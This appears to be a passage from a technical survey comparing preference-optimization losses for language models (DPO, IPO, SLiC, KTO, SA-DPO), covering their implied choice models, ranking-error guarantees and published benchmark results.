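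In language models, almost every possible response is in that position. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the IPO loss with both responses drawn from the reference policy, which meets the coverage condition given unlimited data, but a real dataset contains only a few responses per prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty in IPO's objective then fails in practice, as it does for DPO. They propose a separate loss term that rewards the policy for keeping high probability on the reference policy's training examples. Unlike IPO's fixed target, this term restrains the policy on text outside the comparisons.

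### One target for every pair

When each pair has one label and the model can fit them all, IPO gives every pair the same gap, 1/(2τ), whether 51% or 99% of annotators would prefer the winner. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes this uniform target because it strengthens the training signal on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on pairs where one response is clearly better. The criticism is strongest if the model memorizes individual pairs. If it learns general features instead, contradictory labels on similar pairs partly cancel, and the gap moves towards (p − ½)/τ.

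A fixed target can also be too small. Chen and colleagues show that IPO's loss can be zero while the policy still ranks a pair in the wrong order. Minimizing the loss raises the preferred response's log-odds by 1/(2τ) relative to the reference policy, which cannot reverse the order if the reference favors the rejected response by more than that. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the preferred response e⁵⁰ times less probability than the rejected one. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so a policy with zero loss still favors the rejected response by a factor of e⁴⁵. Reversing the order would require τ below 0.01.

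IPO sets the same target for every pair, so a target large enough to correct the reference policy's worst errors also applies to pairs that policy already ranks correctly and to pairs with wrong labels.

### IPO's record on language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a few responses and left language models to later work. Part of IPO's advantage over DPO in the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues (2024) comes from how τ is scaled, since the same τ corresponds to smaller gaps in IPO than in DPO.

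A fairer test lets each method use its own best τ. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned τ and the learning rate separately for eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). For summarization, GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in a validation set of 500 posts. For mathematics, the score was the average share of correct answers on six benchmarks.

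| Task and model | DPO | IPO | Best τ, DPO | Best τ, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The differences are too small to favor either method, since sampling error alone on 500 summaries is more than one percentage point. On general instructions, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the eight methods with Mistral 7B, but no method was consistently best with the smallest Llama model. At larger scales, the clearest difference was that losses that score each response separately did worse than losses that compare two responses, which include DPO and IPO.

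If the overfitting argument is right, IPO should have its greatest advantage over DPO on mathematics, where the preference for a right answer over a wrong one is nearly certain. But DPO did at least as well as IPO in the mathematics results. These results may not settle the question, since driving a wrong answer's probability towards zero may do no harm.

The tuned values of τ suggest another reason for the similar results. On general instructions, IPO's best τ was 0.001 for all three models, which makes the target gap 500. A gap that large corresponds to a factor of e⁵⁰⁰ in the odds, so the bound hardly restrains the policy. While the gaps are much smaller than the target, the loss pushes every pair with nearly the same force. DPO's best τ for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003. If a pair's gap in that model reached 100, IPO would still push with 80% of its initial force and DPO with 85%. The two losses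 are nearly the same in practice at these settings, so the comparison is little evidence for or against a finite target.

*ConfPO* (2025) likewise lists IPO among the variants that have shown no consistent advantage over DPO. But comparisons at the best settings do not test IPO's main intended benefit, which is limiting the damage when a developer trains for too long or regularizes too little. The results of Rafailov and colleagues are more relevant to that benefit, and they suggest that IPO may degrade less in these cases, even if its best models are no better.

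*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo et al., 2025) extends IPO to constrained objectives. The method maximizes the probability that annotators prefer the policy's responses while limiting the probability that they judge those responses more costly, for example more harmful. It first trains a policy on the ordinary preferences. It then uses that policy to build a second squared loss that also includes the cost judgments, and adjusts the weight on the constraint during training. Wei and colleagues prove bounds on how much preference the policy loses and how far it violates the constraint, without assuming Bradley–Terry. They report a good balance between preference and cost on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

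### Length averaging and other implementation problems

Results for IPO also depend on whether the software sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens or averages them. *RainbowPO* (2024) and Gorbatovski and colleagues both classify the published loss as having no length normalization, which means that it uses sums. An implementation that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|, has a different optimum:

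log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = |y| [B(y)/τ + k],

where the constant k makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with the same average win rate can then change by very different amounts because one is longer. This is no longer the solution of the original objective with its KL penalty.

Averaging also changes the meaning of τ. At τ = 0.1, the target in the published loss is a total gap of 5. With averaging, the target is a gap of 5 per token, or about 1,000 in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. Without averaging, a developer would need τ = 0.0005 to get the same target. A comparison that reports only τ can therefore make IPO look far too cautious or far too aggressive.

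The papers also scale the loss differently, though this discrepancy is less serious. Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by τ, Gorbatovski and colleagues leave it unscaled, and *C2-DPO* writes it as (τh − ½)², which is τ² times the unscaled version. All three have the same minimum, but at τ = 0.001 the *C2-DPO* loss and its gradients are a million times smaller than the unscaled ones. Adam largely cancels such a constant factor, but plain gradient descent does not, and the factor also matters if the developer adds IPO to another loss.

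## The choice models implied by hinge, squared and prospect-theory losses

IPO's squared loss brings a linear link function with it, although nobody chose that link as a theory of how people decide. We can work out the choice model behind any other preference loss in the same way. Take one pair in which a share p of annotators prefers the first response, and write u for that response's implied reward gap, τh, over the second. Let f(u) be the loss when the first response wins, so that the loss is f(−u) when the second wins. With unlimited labels, the average loss on the pair is

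p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u).

If f is smooth, the best gap makes the derivative zero, so p f'(u) = (1 − p) f'(−u). Solving for p gives

p = f'(−u) / [f'(u) + f'(−u)].

This is the loss's link function, the preference probability for which a gap of u is optimal. For DPO's logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), the formula gives σ(u), the Bradley–Terry model. For the exponential loss, e^(−u), it gives σ(2u), which is Bradley–Terry with scores half as large. For the squared loss, (u − 1)², it gives (1 + u)/2.

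| Loss | Best gap u | p = 0.55 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.99 | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log-odds of p | 0.20 | 1.39 | 4.60 | σ(u) |
| Exponential | half the log-odds | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.30 | σ(2u) |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | (1 + u)/2 |
| Hinge | sign of 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), has a corner, so it needs a separate argument. For gaps u between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 − (2p − 1)u, a straight line that slopes down when p is above one half. Beyond a gap of 1 the loss rises, because the minority's labels still add to it. The best gap is therefore 1 for every p between one half and 1. This gap shows which response the majority prefers, but p can't be recovered from it.

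Two losses with the same choice model can still disagree when that model is wrong. In the triangle with three consistent preferences of 0.8, the logistic loss predicts 0.725, 0.725 and 0.875, while the exponential loss predicts 0.716, 0.716 and 0.864. The squared loss gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The hinge loss sets the gaps at 1, 1 and 2, because the third must equal the sum of the other two. In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, the hinge loss doesn't select a policy, because every policy whose three gaps lie between −1 and 1 has the same loss.

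### The unified family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for such methods. Choosing the better of two responses is a binary classification problem, so a developer can apply any standard classification loss to τh. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives a version of SLiC, which is described below. The recipe also produced three new methods, based on the exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses.

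The Savage loss, [1 − σ(u)]², is the squared difference between the label and the predicted preference, and Square χPO uses the same loss. The gap that minimizes its expected value is the log-odds, so it is another Bradley–Terry method. The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − u)², has the same linear link as IPO. The two differ on a unanimous pair, where the truncated loss, unlike IPO's, does not penalize a gap above 1.

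Values of τ can't be compared directly across papers because they scale it differently. Tang and colleagues write IPO's target as τh = 1, as do Raheja and Pochhi, while *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) keeps the original τh = ½. A τ of 0.2 in the first convention gives the same loss, up to a constant factor, as a τ of 0.1 in the second.

Tang and colleagues also explain why the same τ restrains the policy more under some losses than others. Near the reference policy, where u is small, any smooth loss resembles a parabola. It then behaves like the squared loss with τ replaced by

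τ f''(0) / |f'(0)|.

The ratio f''(0)/|f'(0)| is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and ½ for the logistic loss used in DPO, so DPO needs twice the τ for the same strength of regularization. This ratio also sets the slope of the link function at the point where both responses are equally likely to be preferred. For small gaps, the difference in regularization described in the paper is therefore also a difference in choice model.

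The tail of the loss matters more for large gaps. On a unanimous pair, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses always reward a wider gap, though by less and less. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop rewarding a wider gap once it reaches 1, and the squared loss penalizes gaps above 1. In Azar and colleagues' three-response experiment at τ = 1, the first three losses led to a policy that always chose A, while the other three kept the policy closer to the reference.

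None of these losses controls the KL divergence directly. They measure departures from the reference policy on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty measures them on responses sampled from the current policy. Tang and colleagues built a small example from mixtures of normal distributions in which the data-based measure has low points far from the reference policy. When they trained language models, the two measures rose together at first but stopped doing so once the policy had moved far from the reference, which happened at small τ.

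Their main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, treated as ground truth, relabeled the training pairs and later judged the results. For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, with peaks of about the same height at similar KL divergences. The squared and truncated squared losses did best with τ near 1, and the others with τ near 10. Because one model supplied every label, the data contained little of the disagreement that would distinguish the choice models. But the losses also performed about equally well in a second experiment, which used the original human comparisons and had the language model PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries.

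### SLiC and its fixed margin

The hinge loss came into preference training with SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted it to human feedback with the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The first term is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by δ. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the policy to imitate a target response y_ref, such as a human-written summary. This keeps the policy near its starting point, so training doesn't require a second model in memory.

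The experiments used a margin of δ = 1. If annotators split 55–45 on a pair, the first term alone is lowest when the policy favors the majority's response by e to 1, or 73% to 27%. The minimum is at the same point if they split 99–1, so a policy that minimizes this term reproduces the annotators' split only if that split is 73–27.

Many later papers use "SLiC" for a hinge loss on τh, which reintroduces the reference policy. *AMaPO* (2025) gives the loss both with and without the reference policy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the version with it as a one-word option in TRL, a software library for training language models, with τ = 0.1. At that setting, the hinge loss raises the odds of the preferred response about 22,000-fold for a 55–45 majority, while DPO would raise them 7-fold and IPO, in its original form, 1.6-fold. For a 99–1 majority, the hinge loss again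 gives 22,000, far less than DPO's factor of about 10²⁰.

Treating all majorities alike is riskiest when the majority is uncertain. If 55% of all annotators prefer a response and ten of them label the pair, there is a 26% chance that most of the ten choose the other response. Minimizing the hinge loss would then require the full gap in the wrong direction. After a 6–4 split, DPO's implied gap is only 0.41.

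A short training run weakens this effect, because the average gradient on a pair is proportional to 2p − 1. A 55–45 pair moves towards its margin about a tenth as fast as a 99–1 pair, so stopping early leaves it with a smaller gap. How much the gaps differ then depends on training time and the learning rate, neither of which is chosen to model annotators.

The first term of the original SLiC loss compares the policy's own probabilities for the two responses, so it stays positive until the chosen response is more probable. IPO's loss can be zero while the policy still ranks a pair in the wrong order.

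Zhao and colleagues got their best results by training on newly generated pairs. The model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament to pick winners. Human raters preferred the resulting 770-million-parameter model to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, by 66% to 34%. Its summaries were longer, though, and the two models were about equal among summaries of similar length. When they trained directly on the recorded human comparisons, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer, so they had to use the ranking model to choose a checkpoint.

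### KTO and prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) for data in which each response is individually labeled good or bad, as when users click thumbs up or thumbs down, so it does not need comparisons. Such labels are cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons.

The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains for the median person.

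KTO treats the log-ratio r(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the outcome and gives it the value

λ_D σ(τ(r(y) − z₀)) if y is labeled good, and

λ_U σ(τ(z₀ − r(y))) if y is labeled bad.

Training maximizes the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function because the original power function made training numerically unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U let good and bad responses count differently. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses would be slow, so the software estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and it replaces a negative estimate with zero. It computes the gradient as if z₀ did not depend on the policy.

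The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, so KTO as normally used has no loss aversion, although Raheja and Pochhi cite loss aversion in describing its losses as asymmetric. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend the reverse, slightly favoring good examples by setting λ_D times the number of good examples to between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. They also accept that a value function for money is almost certainly wrong for text.

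### The majority threshold in KTO

Suppose a share p of the labels for one response are good, and now write u for τ(r(y) − z₀), the response's own implied reward relative to the reference point. Its expected value is

p λ_D σ(u) + (1 − p) λ_U σ(−u) = (1 − p) λ_U + [p λ_D − (1 − p) λ_U] σ(u).

If z₀ stays fixed, this is a straight line in σ(u), so no moderate u is ever best. The expected value keeps rising as u goes to infinity if p is above

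λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U),

and it keeps rising as u goes to minus infinity if p is below. With equal weights the threshold is one half. A response with 51% good labels has the same optimum as one with 99%, and, unlike under the hinge loss, that optimum is infinite.

The reference point moves during real training, but this doesn't always keep the policy from becoming extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues analyze a prompt with two possible responses and contradictory labels. With equal weights, every update raises the odds of the majority's preferred response, whatever the current policy, so long enough training would make the policy always give that response, at any τ. Azar and colleagues objected that DPO does this when a preference is certain. KTO does it for any majority, though the gap again grows only logarithmically.

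Developers who have comparisons can use KTO by labeling every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the share of good labels for a response is its average win rate. KTO with equal weights then pushes up every response whose average win rate is above one half and pushes down the rest. In the four-response example from the IPO paper, it would raise only the fourth. The first, at 0.4975, would fall much more slowly than the second, at 0.3775.

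Changing the weights moves the threshold. At the lower end of the recommended range, the threshold equals the share of good labels in the whole dataset, so training raises a response's probability if its approval rate is above average. This makes sense when bad labels greatly outnumber good ones. But if the dataset's approval rate is 50% and the best available answer to a hard question gets 30%, training on unpaired data lowers that answer's probability. Training on a comparison with a worse answer to the same question would have raised it.

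### The defense under noisy and conflicting labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues regard the saturation as an advantage. In KTO, a label's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), which approaches zero as u moves far from zero in either direction. If the policy already gives a response a very low implied reward and the label calls it good, the label may well be a mistake, and KTO largely ignores it. When the implied reward gap is 3, DPO gives a label that contradicts the policy about 20 times the weight of one that agrees with it. KTO gives the two equal weight at u = 3, so the more common label determines the direction of the update.

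"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges that KTO may underfit when a label contradicts the policy because it contains information the policy has not yet learned. The paper recommends a smaller τ and more passes through the data in that case, and predicts that DPO will do better when labels are clean and consistent. It also notes that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

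Their second argument concerns a poor reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy favors the worse response by 20 to 1. DPO's optimal policy still favors that response by 5 to 1, while KTO keeps raising the odds of the better one. But the theorem unevenly compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates, and DPO's updates also favor the majority until DPO reaches its optimum. The difference is that the KL penalty makes DPO stop, and a developer who distrusts the reference policy could choose a smaller τ instead.

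The theorem is only about disagreement, because two responses cannot form a cycle, although Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the result as better handling of intransitive feedback. In a balanced cycle such as the one with 2/3 preferences, every response has an average win rate of one half, and the average gradient of equally weighted KTO is zero at the reference policy.

### Whether a loss can avoid assuming a choice model

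The loss determines how large a gap each preference probability produces, even though Tang and colleagues say that their family of losses makes no assumption about the structure of preferences. Their claim is true in the sense that developers can minimize any of these losses on any data.

The hinge loss and KTO come closest to having no choice model, since no link function fits them. But they suit careless labeling, in which everyone agrees on the better response but a fixed share of labels is wrong at random. The size of the majority then doesn't show how much better the response is, so a method loses nothing by using only which response the majority preferred. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry, a 99% preference shows a much larger difference in quality than a 55% one, and these methods discard that information.

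*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) makes a stronger claim of independence, that developers "can completely forget the human choice part" of DPO. Its theory covers every choice model that applies an increasing link to a difference of scores, and also allows for annotators who decline to choose. The main theorem is that any strictly increasing loss function is compatible with any such link, because some strictly proper loss connects them. A proper loss has its lowest average when the prediction equals the true probability.

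The theorem is correct but doesn't justify the advice. A proper loss for two outcomes has two parts, one for each label, and the theorem matches the training loss to only one of them. In training, the same function ψ applies whichever response wins, so the average on a pair is

p ψ(−u) + (1 − p) ψ(u).

In this expression, the loss and p alone determine the best u, whatever link the developer prefers. The best u agrees with that link only if the second part of the proper loss mirrors the first, as it does for DPO's logistic loss with the logistic link.

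If the loss doesn't match the choice model's link, training produces the wrong score gaps. Under the normal link in Thurstone's model, for example, a preference of 0.8 means a score gap of 0.84, and a preference of 0.99 means a gap of 2.33. Training with DPO's loss gives 1.39 and 4.60 instead. Rescaling τ cannot correct both, because the first gap is 1.65 times as large as it should be and the second is almost twice as large. A developer who ignores the link therefore accepts the one that the loss implies.

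Zhou and colleagues show that useful losses need not be convex, as the Savage loss had already suggested. Their theory excludes losses that rise again once the margin passes a target, as IPO's does, so their table of examples replaces IPO's loss with a version that stays flat beyond the target. Every model they cover gives each response a single score, so none can represent cyclic preferences.

### How the losses compare in practice

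In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a large set of machine-labeled comparisons. The model solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO reached 50.0% with only one response from each pair, which halved the data. People also judged responses from models trained on another dataset against reference answers. They preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each. In a separate test, KTO matched or beat DPO after 90% of its good examples were removed.

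The variations on KTO's value function are better evidence about the choice model. Replacing σ with log σ gives each response a logistic loss, whose optimal u is the log-odds of a good label. This change alone lowered the GSM8K score to 42.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it lowered the score from 52.6% to 43.2%, close to DPO's 44.1%. Removing the saturating value function therefore eliminated most of KTO's advantage on these tests.

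The majority threshold cannot be the whole reason, because a version with a linear value function has the same threshold but no saturation, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1%. The reduced weight on extreme examples probably matters more than the threshold. Each version might also have needed its own learning rate, since KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

The same paper compared SLiC with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. This version of SLiC used raw log-probabilities and no reference policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge loss.

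Later comparisons have been less favorable to KTO's approach. The eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned separately include APO-Zero, whose loss is the same as KTO's on paired data with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had these win rates:

| Method | How it uses the pair | ArenaHard win rate |
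|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic loss on the gap | 19.0% |
| IPO | Squared loss on the gap | 19.1% |
| APO-Zero | KTO-like value for each response | 17.3% |

The margins of error are nearly two points, so APO-Zero's deficit could be due to chance. On summaries of Reddit posts, APO-Zero had the highest win rate of all eight methods, 92.6%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that losses on single responses use part of a model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. This should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has some capacity but not enough both to shift the scores and to rank the responses well.

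APO-Zero is an imperfect substitute for KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed KTO's reference point at zero, its GSM8K score fell by 4 points, though it remained well above DPO's. But they took DPO's learning rate from the original DPO paper, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over at least six values of τ and four learning rates for every method. Some of KTO's early lead may therefore have come from DPO being undertuned. *ConfPO* also lists SLiC and KTO among the variants without a consistent advantage over DPO.

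## What a loss can guarantee when the link function is unknown

Each preference loss assumes its own link function, but nobody knows which link annotators follow. A developer might therefore try to learn only which response in each pair the majority prefers. Many losses achieve this under any link if the model can score every pair separately, but a policy cannot do that because it gives each response a single probability.

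### Ranking each pair as the majority does

A model's ranking accuracy is the chance that its predicted choice agrees with that of a randomly drawn annotator, with half credit for ties. Accuracy is highest when the model predicts the majority's choice for every pair. If 80% of annotators prefer one response in every pair, the highest possible accuracy is 80%. The excess ranking error is the highest possible accuracy minus the model's accuracy.

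Developers can't minimize this error by following its gradient, because it changes only when a gap crosses zero. They instead minimize a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) derived a general relationship between this error and any nonnegative surrogate loss in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. A loss has surrogate calibration if predicting the minority's choice, or a tie, always has a higher average loss than the best prediction. Despite the name, this property does not require predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

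A convex loss f has surrogate calibration exactly when it has a negative slope, and no corner, at a gap of u = 0. To see why this is enough, suppose a share p of annotators prefers the first response. The average loss then has slope (2p − 1)f'(0) at zero. If p is above one half, this slope is negative, so the minimum of the convex average loss must lie at a positive gap. The logistic, squared and hinge losses all meet this condition. The loss max(0, −u) fails because it has a corner at zero, and a gap of zero minimizes its average whatever annotators prefer.

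With unlimited data and a separate gap for each pair, the logistic, squared and hinge losses would therefore all reach the highest possible accuracy, even if the link were wrong or the preferences contained cycles.

### From excess loss to ranking errors

Wills and colleagues state the guarantee for the logistic loss as an inequality:

excess ranking error ≤ √2 × √(excess logistic loss).

On a single pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true preference p and the prediction q. Pinsker's inequality bounds |p − q| by the square root of half this divergence. Predicting the wrong choice lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q| because a wrong prediction puts p and q on opposite sides of one half. Combining the two bounds gives the factor √2. The inequality also holds for averages over pairs because the square root is concave.

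Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a response and the model predicts 49%. The excess loss is 0.0072, so the inequality allows an excess ranking error of 0.12, close to the actual 0.10. The inequality is much looser for large majorities. If 80% of annotators prefer one response in every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.50. For a model with an average loss of 0.51, the inequality allows accuracy to fall 14 percentage points below the maximum. But each misranked pair has an excess loss of at least 0.19, so the model can misrank at most about 5% of pairs, which lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

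A developer who measures a loss of 0.51 also needs to know how much annotators disagree. If they always agreed, the lowest possible loss would be zero and the inequality would allow any accuracy. Limited data weakens the guarantee further. Wills and colleagues extend the guarantee to a trained network, adding terms for the network's size, the triangle curl of the preferences and the number of comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons and scores limited to between −5 and 5, one sampling term alone allows an excess ranking error of 0.47 at 95% confidence.

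A policy's predicted choice is the response that training has made more likely relative to the other response in the pair, compared with the reference policy. Wills and colleagues therefore caution that high ranking accuracy does not establish that the model writes better responses. The policy may still favor the worse response, or both responses may have become less likely.

### Where single scores break the guarantee

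The inequality still holds for policies, but a policy may not be able to reduce the excess loss to zero, because its gaps are differences between scores. In that case, minimizing the loss may not maximize accuracy. In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, the logistic loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Ranking them A, B, C would match the majority preference on two of the three pairs, for an accuracy of 56%.

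A wrong link can also reverse a ranking when the preferences have a consistent order. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, 95% of annotators prefer A to C, 80% prefer B to D, and 80% prefer D to C. A's score is then 2.94 above C's and B's is 2.77 above C's, so about 54% of annotators prefer A to B. The squared loss is minimized for each pair by a score gap of 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of annotators who prefer the first item. If nearly all comparisons involve the first three pairs, this loss puts A 0.9 above C but B 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 above C, and so ranks B above A. The logistic loss ranks them correctly because its link is the true one, but it could make the same kind of mistake if another link were true.

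Surrogate calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) proves this for the related problem of scoring individual examples so that positive ones rank above negative ones. The hinge loss has surrogate calibration there, but minimizing it does not always give the best ranking.

The hinge loss can fail in preference training too, even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose annotators compare three pairs equally often, and 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and about 65% prefer A to C. The hinge loss is lowest when A and B have the same score, 1 above C's, even though the majority prefers A to B. Raising A above B would either widen the A–C gap beyond 1, where the minority's labels add loss and the majority's no longer reduce it, or narrow the B–C gap, which adds more loss than it removes because the majority for B over C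 is larger than the majority for A over B.

Even a perfect ranking does not determine the policy that KL-regularized training should produce. Consider three responses with rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 51%, 46% and 3%. If the rewards are instead 3, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same but the probabilities are 91%, 5% and 5%. A method that learns only the majority's choices cannot distinguish these two cases.

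### A negative theorem for limited models

Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that minimizing the DPO loss gives no meaningful guarantee about ranking for neural networks. They consider a class of models that includes one that ties every pair and, for any given pair, one that ranks it correctly. They also assume that for any positive ε, there are two different responses whose gap is smaller than ε in every model in the class. They call this property equicontinuity and have near-synonymous responses in mind.

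For such a class, we would want a bound on the excess ranking error that holds for any preferences and shrinks smoothly as the excess loss goes to zero, with both quantities measured against the best model in the class. The theorem shows that any bound that holds for all preferences must allow a ranking error of 1, the worst possible, however small the excess loss is.

The proof uses one pair of responses whose gap is below 0.01 in every model, and assumes everyone prefers the second. A model that ties them has a logistic loss of 0.693, and no model in the class can get below 0.688, so the tying model's excess loss is at most 0.005. The paper counts a tie as a prediction for the first response, so this model's ranking error is 1. Using pairs with smaller gaps brings the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero while the error stays at 1. The argument also works without the tie rule if the model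 very slightly favors the first response.

This is consistent with the √2 inequality, which measures excess loss against an unrestricted predictor. That predictor's loss on a unanimous pair is zero, so the tying model's excess loss is 0.693, which is too large for the inequality to limit the error.

The abstract states that minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, which goes further than the theorem and is true only of the excess loss within the class. Each misranked label has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so the share of misranked labels can't exceed the average loss divided by log 2. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.069 misranks at most 10% of the labels.

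Equicontinuity is also doubtful for large language models. If a model ranks a pair correctly and its logits (the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities) can grow freely, scaling them up makes the gap arbitrarily large. Such a pair therefore can't have a tiny gap in every model. Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the DPO loss to zero ranks every pair in the data correctly if there are finitely many pairs, their labels are unanimous and consistent, and the model can rank them all correctly. This guarantee relies on separation, the same condition that makes DPO's gaps infinite.

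The theorem is more relevant when something keeps the gaps small, such as a short training run or a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights that developers train instead of the full model). Even then, the failure occurs on pairs that the model can barely distinguish. Misranking such a pair does little harm if the two responses are paraphrases, but it can matter if they are solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in only one digit, because one may be right and the other wrong.

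### Margins and SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is a margin. If every model in the class separated every pair by an implied reward gap of at least γ, the excess ranking error under the DPO loss would be at most the excess loss divided by γ. But a continuous network that favors y for one prompt and y' for another must pass through a tie somewhere between them. They therefore put the margin into the loss instead, replacing f(u) with f(u − γ), which penalizes the model unless the winner leads by a comfortable amount. The new bound is

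excess ranking error ≤ (excess loss with the margin) / f(−γ) + A,

where A reflects how far the models in the class fall short of the margin.

This doesn't fix the single-pair example. With γ = 1 and gaps below 0.01, A is at least 0.994, so the bound still allows almost any error. If gaps can grow freely and the labels are consistent, A vanishes, but ordinary DPO also has a guarantee then. The paper's claim that a margin is necessary is therefore hard to accept, because adding one leaves the problem in the term A.

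A margin also changes the choice model that the loss implies. With a margin of γ = 1, the gap that minimizes the logistic loss rises from 1.39 to 2.15 for a pair with a preference of 0.8, and from 0.20 to 0.37 for a pair with a preference of 0.55. For unanimous pairs, the best gap is still infinite.

A fixed margin demands the same lead for two paraphrases as for a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to how different the responses are:

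L = −E[log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l) − c d(y_w, y_l))],

where d is the distance in meaning between the responses and c sets the scale. In the main experiments, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, numerical vectors that represent their meaning.

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin and no reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset, and split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning. The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked correctly.

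| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The Qwen model trained with SA-DPO also beat the one trained with DPO in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts, as judged by PairRM, a model that compares responses. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO probably did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

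The reason for the gain is also unclear. Mohri and Zhong tuned SimPO's margin on validation data, and SA-DPO's average margin matched it, but they describe no similar tuning of τ for DPO. A margin widens the gaps, and a different τ might too, so some of the gain could come from better-chosen settings. They also did not test DPO with a fixed margin and its reference model, which would have isolated the effect of adapting the margin to each pair.

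In a test on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO's loss stalled at 0.170 and its average gap was about 1.7, while SA-DPO's loss fell to 0.003 and its gap reached about 6.3. Mohri and Zhong attribute DPO's result to forcing a margin on synonyms, but this explanation fits the test poorly. DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO, which should require less separation between similar responses, separated them far more.

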